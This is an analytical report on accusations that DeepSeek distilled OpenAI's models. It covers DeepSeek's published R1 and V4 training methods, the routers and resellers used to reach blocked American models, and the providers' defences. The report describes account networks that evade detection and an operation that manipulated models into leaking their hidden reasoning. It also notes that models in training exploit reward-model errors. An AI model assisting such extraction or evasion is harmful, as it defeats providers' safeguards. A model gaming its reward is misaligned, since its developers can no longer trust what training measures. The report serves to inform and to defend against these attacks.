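By 2026 the accusations against DeepSeek cited many sources, but many of these relied on the same few observations. In the clearest example, Mahmood told the committee in April 2026 that "independent reporting" had corroborated the committee's 2025 finding, and cited two news stories from 29 January 2025. One was a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was investigating DeepSeek. The other was Nolan's article on Sacks's remark, in which OpenAI refused to describe its evidence. Both stories concerned OpenAI's own suspicions and appeared eleven weeks before the finding they were supposed to corroborate.

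Mahmood also narrowed the committee's finding. The committee had written of "leading U.S. AI models", but he told its members they had concluded that DeepSeek created R1 from OpenAI's models.

Mahmood also differed from his sources on scale. Citing DeepSeek's paper on R1, he estimated that the company's researchers had probably used "a few accounts" to produce a few thousand examples in the original campaign. The committee had written of dozens of accounts, and Microsoft's researchers had seen a large amount of data leave. These figures could describe different activities, but Mahmood did not try to reconcile them. He still said the distillation was so substantial that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT.

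Just Security lists Microsoft's 2024 observation, Sacks's remark and the February 2026 disclosures as signs of growing evidence. Microsoft's observation counts as separate evidence because its researchers noticed the activity and then alerted OpenAI. Sacks's remark would count only if he had a source other than OpenAI, and he never named one.

FDD wrote that after R1's launch both OpenAI and Microsoft "claimed" that DeepSeek had partly trained it on ChatGPT. OpenAI had said in its statement only that DeepSeek may have distilled its models. Microsoft had declined to comment to Bloomberg, and anonymous sources had disclosed its researchers' suspicions.

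Apart from repetitions, the public record before the memo contained Microsoft's report of large data withdrawals, OpenAI's review of accounts and requests, and OpenAI's comparison of R1's writing with that of its own models. The first two may describe some of the same traffic, because OpenAI's review probably included the accounts Microsoft had reported.

### New and repeated claims in the memo

DeepSeek kept releasing models after the committee's report. Some developers thought its May 2025 update to R1 resembled Google's Gemini, and DeepSeek publicly denied deliberately distilling OpenAI's models. When OpenAI wrote to the committee again in February 2026, its most important new claim was that the conduct had continued despite a year of countermeasures.

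OpenAI's description of how DeepSeek employees concealed themselves was only partly new, since the committee had already reported aliases and disguised payments in 2025. OpenAI now also described access through third-party routers and "new, obfuscated methods", as quoted in the Taipei Times. It also complained about unauthorised resellers, other Chinese developers and occasional activity from Russia.

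OpenAI presented the use of its models to filter data and supply feedback as a sign that distillation had become more sophisticated. But the letter that the committee quoted in April 2025 already contained this accusation against DeepSeek. The practice may have grown or spread to other companies since then, but its inclusion in the memo does not by itself show that DeepSeek had changed its methods.

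The claim about code may not be new either. The code is undated, and OpenAI may have been describing software used for the withdrawals that Microsoft's researchers noticed before R1 came out. FDD nevertheless discussed the memo under a heading that included the words "New Evidence".

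## How does DeepSeek say it built R1 and its successors?

DeepSeek released a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with the model in January 2025 and revised the preprint a year later. In between, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI told the Select Committee that DeepSeek employees extracted reasoning from OpenAI's models and used those models to grade answers and filter training data. DeepSeek says it used only its own models, human annotators and simple programs to produce reasoning, grade answers and filter data.

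### The V3 base model

DeepSeek built R1 from V3 Base, the version of V3 that had been pre-trained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. V3 Base has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

A teacher model could have written some of that text. Developers often add such text, called synthetic data, near the end of pre-training, in the cooldown phase, because clear explanations and worked problems are scarce on the web. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek wrote that V3 Base learned only from "plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic data. It also wrote that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, which is unsurprising because people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online since late 2022.

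DeepSeek gives July 2024 as V3 Base's knowledge cutoff, two months before OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1. If that date is right, the OpenAI text in the crawl came from GPT-4 and similar models, which could write out the steps of a solution but lacked o1's training in long reasoning. The large data withdrawals that Microsoft's researchers noticed in autumn 2024 also came after the cutoff. If DeepSeek took that data and used it for R1, it most likely did so in a later stage of training.

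### R1-Zero and the reward rule

DeepSeek first used V3 Base to make an experimental model, R1-Zero. The company skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Its question bank included about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles.

*DeepSeek-R1* includes a mathematics problem that shows how the reward works. For a positive integer n, let S_n be the smallest possible value of

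$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}$$

where the a_k are positive numbers that add up to 17. Exactly one n makes S_n a whole number, and the task is to find it.

Each square root is the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 2k−1 and a_k. Placed end to end, the long sides form a path that climbs n² in total and moves 17 across. The shortest such path is a straight line, so S_n = √(n⁴ + 289). If this equals a whole number m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. The only pair of factors that works is 1 and 289, which gives n² = 144 and n = 12.

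The program that assigns the reward checks only the final answer, not this reasoning. The model must put its answer in a box, and the program gives 1 if the answer is 12 and 0 otherwise. The model gets a separate reward, with the same weight, for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format.

R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question. DeepSeek then scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

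$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i is its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose four of the 16 attempts reach the correct answer, 12, and all 16 follow the format. The format reward is then the same for every attempt and cancels out. The correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, so training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, described the attempts as guesses that are rewarded if they turn out to be correct.

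Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it checked its own work more often. The word "wait" was almost absent from its reasoning early in training and became common after about step 8,000.

An outside teacher model could have contributed little to this stage, because R1-Zero wrote all the solutions it learned from and a program marked them. A teacher could have saved DeepSeek some work by writing new questions or checking the reference answers, but this would have passed on very little reasoning. DeepSeek also chose not to use a reward model for these questions, because a model in training tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

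### Why R1-Zero matters to the dispute

R1-Zero is DeepSeek's best evidence that it did not need OpenAI's reasoning traces. The model came close to the 79.2% that OpenAI reported for o1 on the 2024 AIME, and DeepSeek says it never trained the model on examples of how to reason. Anyone can download R1-Zero, and other developers have tried the method. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the Nature paper, said these replications suggest that DeepSeek's method is probably good enough without OpenAI's examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

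Reinforcement learning of this kind can only reward solutions that the model already sometimes produces, which weakens the argument. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that V3 Base had seen a large volume of worked reasoning in mathematics and code during pre-training, which enabled it to produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could reward. In their early experiments, two much smaller base models failed to improve meaningfully on AIME problems. If GPT-4 wrote some of the worked reasoning in the web pages used to train V3 Base, OpenAI's models contributed to R1-Zero's ability even if nobody at DeepSeek extracted anything from them.

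To address part of this objection, DeepSeek also applied the same training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were newer than the base model, it scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's version.

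This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason better without exposure to o1. But the training data for Alibaba's model may have included text from older OpenAI models, which were popular long before August 2024. Its scores were also far below R1-Zero's, so the experiment cannot show that V3 Base would have done as well without such text.

Any developer that trains on recent web text picks up some of ChatGPT's answers from public pages. Unlike the conduct OpenAI alleges, this requires no accounts, routers or false names. The AI-written text in V3 Base's training data therefore weakens DeepSeek's claim to have developed R1's reasoning independently, but it does not support the accusation that employees evaded OpenAI's restrictions.

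Deliberately adding a teacher model's outputs to V3 Base's pre-training data would be more damaging. R1-Zero's later training would look the same either way, so the evidence that DeepSeek didn't do this is mainly DeepSeek's own statements.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, produced reasoning that was hard to read, and was weak at writing and general conversation. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3 Base and trained R1 in four stages. Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. In the table, Arena-Hard is a test of open-ended requests in which an OpenAI model judges the answers.

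| Model | Last training stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | First reinforcement learning stage | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Second reinforcement learning stage | 79.8 | 92.3 |

To make R1's cold-start data, DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning questions, had R1-Zero answer each one several times, and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more examples in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek does not name the model when it describes this step, but says later in the same passage that V3 polished the reasoning and put it into the language of the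 question.

DeepSeek says R1-Zero supplied the reasoning traces for this small fine-tuning set. A few thousand clear traces from o1 could have replaced R1-Zero's messy ones and much of the annotators' work. They could also have taught the model a great deal, since V3 Base's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 59.0% after fine-tuning on the set. The set is about as large as the "few thousand examples" that Yusuf Mahmood told the Select Committee DeepSeek had probably extracted.

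DeepSeek's account also offers another explanation for the resemblance OpenAI saw between R1's phrasing and that of its own models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company gave R1 a first-person voice because users like it, and R1's lively reasoning mainly reflects its engineers' choices. Some of OpenAI's phrasing could also have passed from web pages into V3, and from V3 into the rewritten examples used to train R1.

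DeepSeek then ran the first reinforcement learning stage, which repeated the kind of training it had used for R1-Zero. It added a reward for staying in one language, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. A program can count those words, so there was again little need for a teacher model.

DeepSeek next built a much larger training set of about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 were reasoning samples written by the model from the previous stage. The model answered each question several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. Where a simple rule could not judge an answer, V3 compared it with a reference solution. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. The other 200,000 or so samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, and came partly from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3.

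The full set had 804,745 samples, nearly half of them in mathematics. They averaged 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion in total. DeepSeek used the set to fine-tune V3 Base again from the start, so R1 got much of its reasoning ability by distillation from one of DeepSeek's own models. The company also used the set to distil six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

OpenAI's outputs could have had the most effect at this stage. DeepSeek could have used them in place of its own model's solutions, in place of V3's judgements of which answers were correct, or to filter out unreadable text. They could also have been in the data that DeepSeek reused from V3's fine-tuning. If several thousand of the 800,000 samples had come from GPT-4o or o1, nobody could tell from R1's test scores.

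**The second reinforcement stage.** Finally, DeepSeek trained the model on a mixture of reasoning questions and general requests. A request for a short poem, for example, has no reference answer, so DeepSeek used reward models. To train the one for helpfulness, it had V3 compare each pair of answers four times, averaged the results, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference. It trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

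A stronger teacher model could have replaced V3 as the judge, and OpenAI alleged this kind of grading. The last stage raised R1's Arena-Hard score by almost 17 points and its AIME score by less than two. If DeepSeek did use OpenAI's models as graders at this stage, they probably improved R1's conversation more than its mathematics. DeepSeek used these preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit the reward model's errors.

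### What DeepSeek denies and what it admits

DeepSeek made its clearest denial during peer review, when its researchers told Nature's referees, according to Scientific American, that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples that OpenAI's models had generated. This contradicts the theory that DeepSeek built R1 from o1's reasoning traces.

DeepSeek's statement about pre-training is more qualified. Its researchers wrote that they "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" in the cooldown phase. They conceded that V3 Base may have "indirectly" gained knowledge from other powerful models through web pages with "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". The word "intentionally" is reasonable, because no developer can find every AI-written page in trillions of tokens, but it means DeepSeek does not claim that V3 Base was free of OpenAI's text.

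These statements do not cover everything OpenAI alleged. DeepSeek's denial to the referees covered reasoning examples, but not the use of OpenAI's models as graders, filters or a source of ordinary answers about, say, history or cooking. DeepSeek does say that it used V3, human annotators and simple rules for grading and filtering, which conflicts with OpenAI's account even without an explicit denial. The statements also do not mention Claude or Gemini, and because they concern V3 and R1, they cannot answer OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek's conduct in 2026.

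Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *DeepSeek Transparency Report* repeats the statement about web pages and e-books. It also quotes DeepSeek as saying it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements. The two statements are compatible if DeepSeek used the purchased data only after pre-training or for other models. But a supplier could have used an American model to write some of the data it provided, with or without telling DeepSeek.

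DeepSeek acknowledges using OpenAI's models for testing. *DeepSeek-R1* says the company's researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to judge answers in two tests of R1, including Arena-Hard. They also gave GPT-4o 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions and tried taking the most common of 16 answers to each, which alone would have produced nearly 6,000 answers. For o1, they relied on OpenAI's published scores because the model's API was hard to reach from mainland China.

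DeepSeek's paper therefore supports part of OpenAI's claim about access, but not the part about disguised accounts. Testing on this scale could be an innocent explanation for some of the traffic, but it would not explain millions of requests.

Elizabeth Gibney asked two researchers about DeepSeek's denial for a Nature article that Scientific American reprinted. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall said he could not be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. His caution is justified, because referees judge whether a training method is plausible without observing the training itself.

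The training data would help, but DeepSeek has published only samples of it. In the revised preprint, DeepSeek says it uploaded its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data for the reviewers and is releasing the data to the public, but "xxx" appears where the web address should be. Even with the complete set, a reader might not be able to tell which model had written each solution.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

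DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's memo. The larger of its two versions, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 32 trillion tokens. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was about three to six months behind the best American models.

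After pre-training, DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each of several fields, such as mathematics, coding and work as an agent. It first used supervised fine-tuning to train each expert on examples from its field, then applied reinforcement learning with the same group-scoring method as for R1, guided by reward models suited to the field.

DeepSeek then combined the experts into one model by a method called on-policy distillation. The combined model, as the student, writes the answers itself, and the experts, as its teachers, supply their own probabilities for each token. Training reduces the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two:

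$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

In this formula, q_i is the student's probability for token i and p_i is the teacher's. The sum is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher gives a very low one. For example, if the student is adding 7 and 5 and puts most of its probability on "13", a mathematics expert that puts nearly all of its probability on "12" will produce a large correction at that token.

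DeepSeek says openly that it made V4 by distillation, but that is not an admission of the conduct OpenAI alleged. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek used the teachers' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary and loaded the teachers' parameters into its own system as needed. It could do this only with models whose parameters it had, so GPT and Claude could not have been teachers in this step.

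American models' outputs could have entered earlier, when DeepSeek trained the experts. In its introduction, *DeepSeek-V4* describes the fine-tuning examples only as high-quality and specific to each field. An American model could have written them in place of people or DeepSeek's older models, and could also have graded answers during reinforcement learning. The requests to Claude that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026 were for both kinds of help. Claude's responses would have been available in time for V4, but that model had not yet been released, so neither Anthropic's report nor OpenAI's memo could show that DeepSeek used the responses to train it.

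## How could a blocked company still reach American models?

OpenAI blocks users in China, so a DeepSeek employee needed an account registered elsewhere or an intermediary to reach its models. OpenAI's memo mentioned routers "and other ways that mask their source", a phrase quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. CNAS describes five routes to an American model. Legitimate businesses routinely use four of them: the developer's own API, cloud providers, commercial routers, and routers that users run themselves. The fifth is transfer stations, which resell access without permission.

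CNAS also lists four kinds of evidence, or signals, that can reveal distillation:

- **Prompt signals** are what the requests ask for and what the model answers.
- **Identity signals** include the account's email address, payment card and API key, the secret code that identifies a customer to the API.
- **Network signals** show where a request comes from, such as its internet address and whether that address belongs to an office or a home.
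- **Behavioural signals** appear over time, for example when many accounts use the same template or switch to a new model as soon as it comes out.

### Five routes to a model

A software company that wants to add GPT to its help desk can buy access directly from OpenAI. OpenAI then sees all four signals, although the customer may have given false details. OpenAI has a strong reason to check them, because it could lose far more to a successful imitator than it earns from the imitator's requests.

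The same company might prefer to buy access through a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, where it already runs its other software. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Amazon promises customers that it will not share their prompts or answers with the model's developer, which matters to a business with confidential records. Cloud providers have less reason than developers to look for distillation, because they profit from offering a wide choice of models, including those from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

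Commercial routers, such as OpenRouter and Eden AI, give customers one account and one interface for models from many providers. CNAS calls them "token mixers". Developers use them to manage API keys, cut costs and switch to another model when one fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). A router earns money by handling requests, so it gains little by turning customers away. OpenRouter lets customers restrict their requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but a customer who intends to break the rules can ignore this option.

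Other customers run a router themselves, using free software such as LiteLLM. This gives them the same convenience without sending their prompts through another business. A company that runs LiteLLM with its own OpenAI account is as visible to OpenAI as any direct customer. CNAS calls the attribution problem here "absolute" because no outside router company holds records of who sent what, but the problem is absolute only if the user also uses someone else's account and address.

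Transfer stations sell access without the American developer's authorisation. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, writes in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) that the stations are also technically illegal in China, because they lack the registration that Chinese rules require of AI services, but that most small operators go unpunished. Much of the software they use is legitimate. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, writes that most stations run on One-API or New-API, two open-source tools that anyone can use to spread requests across a pool of accounts.

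The table shows which signals reach the model's developer by each route.

| Route | Prompt | Identity | Network origin | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Yes | The account holder, if the details are true | The address that connects | Everything the account does |
| Cloud provider | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
| Commercial router | Yes | Often only the router | Often only the router | One part, mixed with other customers' requests |
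| Self-hosted router | Yes | Whichever account the user supplies | The user's server, unless disguised | One part, if the user has several providers |
| Transfer station | Yes | An account in another name | The station's server | One part, mixed with other customers' requests |

The table applies when routers and transfer stations send their requests to the developer's own API. If they use a cloud provider instead, the cloud provider sees these signals and the developer may not.

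### One request from Hangzhou

Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou wants GPT to find a bug in her program. She sends the code and her question through a commercial router.

Her connection to the router is encrypted, so the local telecoms company can see that she is exchanging data with the router but can't read her question.

The encryption ends at the router. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a technical paper on the security of these services, the router then checks the engineer's credential, chooses one of its own accounts with a model provider, and attaches that account's credential to the request. It then opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. The router can read the program and the question, and can identify which customer sent them and from what address.

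OpenAI receives the full question over the second connection. It sees the router's account and address, and the request may contain nothing that points to Hangzhou. If the router sends the question to a copy of GPT on Microsoft's cloud instead, Microsoft sees what OpenAI would have seen, and OpenAI may not know about the request.

The answer returns the same way, and the router records the number of tokens to bill the engineer. Only the router's records link a customer in Hangzhou to the request OpenAI answered. CNAS calls these records "bridging data" and notes that the router has no obligation to share them.

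With a transfer station, the engineer would pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and her request would go to a server abroad, often in Hong Kong or Singapore. OpenAI would see an account in someone else's name, and sometimes that person is a victim. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for AI use he never authorised. An investigator who followed the identity signal in that case would find the architect instead of the buyer.

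CNAS warns that some transfer stations send traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, and concludes that prompts and answers reach organisations answerable to the Communist Party. But a carrier would normally see only encrypted data. To read the text, it would need help from the station's operator, though Chinese law could require the operator to help.

The engineer also can't see which model answered her. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, found that some did not supply the models they advertised. Qian reports that in the audit, a service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the official version. A developer that buys training data through a transfer station may therefore be distilling a much weaker model than it paid for. Companies that want reliable data have good reason to check what they receive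 or to use accounts they control.

### Many accounts and several companies

Suppose a developer wants 90,000 answers in a month. Sending 3,000 requests a day from one account would stand out, but 300 accounts would each need to send only ten a day, fewer than many programmers send. If the developer also splits the accounts equally among three providers, each provider sees 100 customers who appear ordinary. Even a provider that realises those accounts are connected will find only a third of the requests.

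Anthropic calls these account networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans. It found one proxy service running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The accounts reached Claude through cloud platforms and Anthropic's own API. Three US agencies described the same tactic in a September 2026 advisory. Chinese companies spread their requests to avoid "single-point detection", according to the advisory as quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The advisory also said that operators switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

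The providers could see more by combining their records, but CNAS says privacy commitments and legal uncertainty limit what they share. A cloud provider that has promised not to show prompts to developers can't hand them over just because a developer is suspicious.

No intermediary can hide the prompt from whoever runs the model, because the model has to process the text to answer it. Encryption protects the request in transit, but the host must decrypt it. Prompt content is therefore the one signal available whichever route a company uses, although on a cloud platform the cloud provider, rather than the model's developer, has it.

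A single prompt usually reveals little about whether its sender is distilling a model. Anthropic gives an example, similar to prompts it has seen, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An accountant might write the same prompt for ordinary work. Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A provider has to compare prompts across accounts to notice this pattern, and it has fewer to compare when the requests are divided among several companies.

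Prompts can show that someone is probably collecting training data, but they rarely show who. To identify the companies involved, Anthropic relied on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases on other companies that had seen the same activity. It said that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Spreading requests over many accounts offers less protection when the accounts have such traits in common. OpenAI could have linked accounts to DeepSeek employees through similar mistakes, even if the requests came through a router.

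### How large is the reseller market?

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the whole market. CNAS reports that the top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms has completed more than 50,000 transactions. The trade is therefore open and busy, but a transaction could be a student's trial purchase or a company's monthly supply, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of users or tokens. CNAS also scanned the internet for installations of One-API and New-API and found unusually many in Hong Kong and Singapore, though some may belong to businesses using the software legitimately.

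Qian also points to Singapore, which had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. Chinese requests relayed through Singapore could partly explain this, because Anthropic would see them as coming from there, but so could heavy use by Singapore's own companies.

Low prices help explain the demand. Qian found transfer stations charging about one yuan for tokens that officially cost a dollar, a discount of 70 to 90 per cent. Some operators collect free trial credits or divide one flat-rate subscription among several customers. Others use stolen payment cards or secretly substitute a cheaper model. The trade has many separate suppliers, including sellers of accounts and foreign phone numbers, so when an AI company closes one station, most of the others stay in business.

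Transfer stations treat bans as an ordinary business expense. CloseAI, a large one, includes a "ban cost" in its published charges. It says that its clients include Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, all of which develop AI models. This is a marketing claim, and even if it is true, those companies' employees may be using American models to write software or translate documents rather than for distillation. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, argue that because these services earn money on each use and face little legal risk, they have an incentive to help with as much distillation as possible. They have the same incentive to serve every other kind of request, and an operator has no need to ask what a customer is doing.

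Most of the published detail concerns Claude. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account if they have a foreign phone number and payment method, while Anthropic more actively bans accounts it believes are Chinese. People seeking GPT may therefore have relied less on resellers, and the size of the Claude resale market is weak evidence about how DeepSeek reached OpenAI's models.

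### Ordinary customers as cover

According to Qian, the buyers include students, professors, hobbyists, programmers and companies that build the models into their own products. Willison lists distillation as a motive only "in some cases", after low prices and getting round regional blocks. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a user in China called resellers a "lifeline" to the best models after Anthropic cracked down on people who connect through virtual private networks. The user also worried about the risk to users' data, a concern that Chinese state media have raised too.

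Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House misread this market by treating proxies as tools a few Chinese laboratories designed for extraction. Her criticism fits the White House better than Anthropic, which did describe commercial services that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. She still makes an important central point, that a request through a transfer station most likely comes from somebody who wanted a good model at a low price.

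The evidence supports the claim that most customers are ordinary users. It is reasonable to suspect that they also send most of the requests, but this is less certain. No one has measured their share of the traffic, and one developer collecting training data could send as many requests as thousands of students.

This makes several signals harder to interpret. An account with very high use may belong to a distiller, or to a reseller that has divided one subscription among strangers. Repeated prompts are common in legitimate work. A coding agent is a program that uses a model to write and run software. It calls the model in a loop, so one person fixing one bug can send dozens of requests with the same opening instructions. A provider that closes a suspicious account may cut off many ordinary users along with the distiller, who can move to another account.

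DeepSeek's engineers have the same everyday reasons to use a reseller, so evidence that one of them did would not by itself show distillation.

Distillers may also get training data from resellers without querying the American models themselves. A transfer station can keep every prompt and answer that passes through it, including long programming sessions in which the user has corrected the model's mistakes. Chinese developers told Qian that some operators make their real profit by selling these logs. She could not verify that or identify the buyers, but she did find collections of Claude's reasoning, of unclear origin, on the sharing site Hugging Face. A company could train on such logs without any of its employees ever opening an account with the American provider, which would see only the original users asking questions for their own purposes.

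## What do American developers do to stop it, and does it work?

OpenAI told the committee in its memo that it uses classifiers to scan for distillation, has staff review suspicious accounts, and bans those it believes are responsible. It also trains its models not to reveal their reasoning, and watches for customers who use them to grade another model's answers. OpenAI had already blocked users in China and required some organisations to verify their identity.

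CNAS credits layered defences of this kind with detecting the major campaigns, but concludes from the size of those campaigns that the defences are not enough by themselves.

### Checks on customers and their requests

Identity checks make false accounts harder to set up, because a distiller needs a plausible organisation behind each one. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that distillers had exploited most often. The checks also burden honest customers, particularly small ones, since a new start-up may have little to prove it is real.

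A classifier is a model that estimates whether requests belong to a distillation campaign. It can check far more traffic than people can, and staff can examine the accounts it flags. A reviewer may notice that a flagged account asking for thousands of worked algebra solutions belongs to a tutoring company. But the review takes time and can mean reading a customer's private prompts.

Distillers' requests often look like those of ordinary customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of advanced AI, warned in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that each of the main distillation methods also has benign uses. For example, distillers use language models to grade the output of other models, but researchers increasingly do this too. A bank that asks GPT to score 5,000 replies from its own customer-service chatbot sends much the same requests as a developer training a rival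 to GPT. According to the Frontier Model Forum, distillers also ask the grader to explain its criteria and how it weighs different errors, but a bank trying to improve its chatbot would want to know that too. OpenAI can therefore use grading patterns to decide which accounts to review, but they are a poor basis for automatic bans.

Google and Anthropic both limit how fast customers can send requests and monitor for coordinated accounts, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026).

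### Protecting the reasoning

American developers put the most effort into protecting chains of thought. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of its o-series models' reasoning, and Anthropic began doing the same with Claude 4. This makes it harder for customers to check the model's work. For example, a programmer whose agent has deleted the wrong file can read a summary of its reasoning but not the step where it went wrong.

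Anthropic has measured how much a distiller loses by getting only summaries of a model's reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while a student trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The full reasoning was clearly more useful, but the student trained on summaries was only 8.6 points behind. 许 does not give the student's score before training, so we can't tell how much it learned from the summaries.

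Hidden reasoning can still leak, because the model can often read it while working on a task and a prompt may induce the model to repeat it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that did this. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to get the protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database, so training models to keep their reasoning private had evidently not been enough. The earliest activity that OpenAI found dated from the first week of July.

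Anthropic announced stronger protections two weeks later. One of them, "preserved thinking", changes how customers' programs handle a conversation. These programs usually resend the whole conversation with each request, so their owners can rewrite the earlier parts. A distiller could use this to try different tricks on the same hidden reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the history. Older Claude models also cannot read the reasoning of newer ones, so a distiller cannot pass it to a model that is easier to fool. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning, so a network of false accounts cannot share it.

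Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to extract reasoning. It has detected requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language and to write it out between special tags. Anthropic lowers the usage limits of accounts that make repeated attempts. Since 24 September, it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

Anthropic says the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but distillation may be even rarer. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from a distiller, and the classifier catches all of those but also flags one honest request in 1,000. In a million requests, it would block 100 from distillers and about 1,000 from honest customers, who would still pay for them. Some developers also had to update their software to work with preserved thinking.

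In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence that the new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". This leaves out ordinary answers, finished code and grades, which distillers can still use. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the estimate would miss any successful new trick. The estimate is good evidence that the known ways of extracting Claude's reasoning have become much less productive, but weaker evidence about distillation as a whole.

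Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. 许 reports that Anthropic acknowledged companies often have a commercial incentive not to stop distillers, since defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

### Sharing data through the Frontier Model Forum

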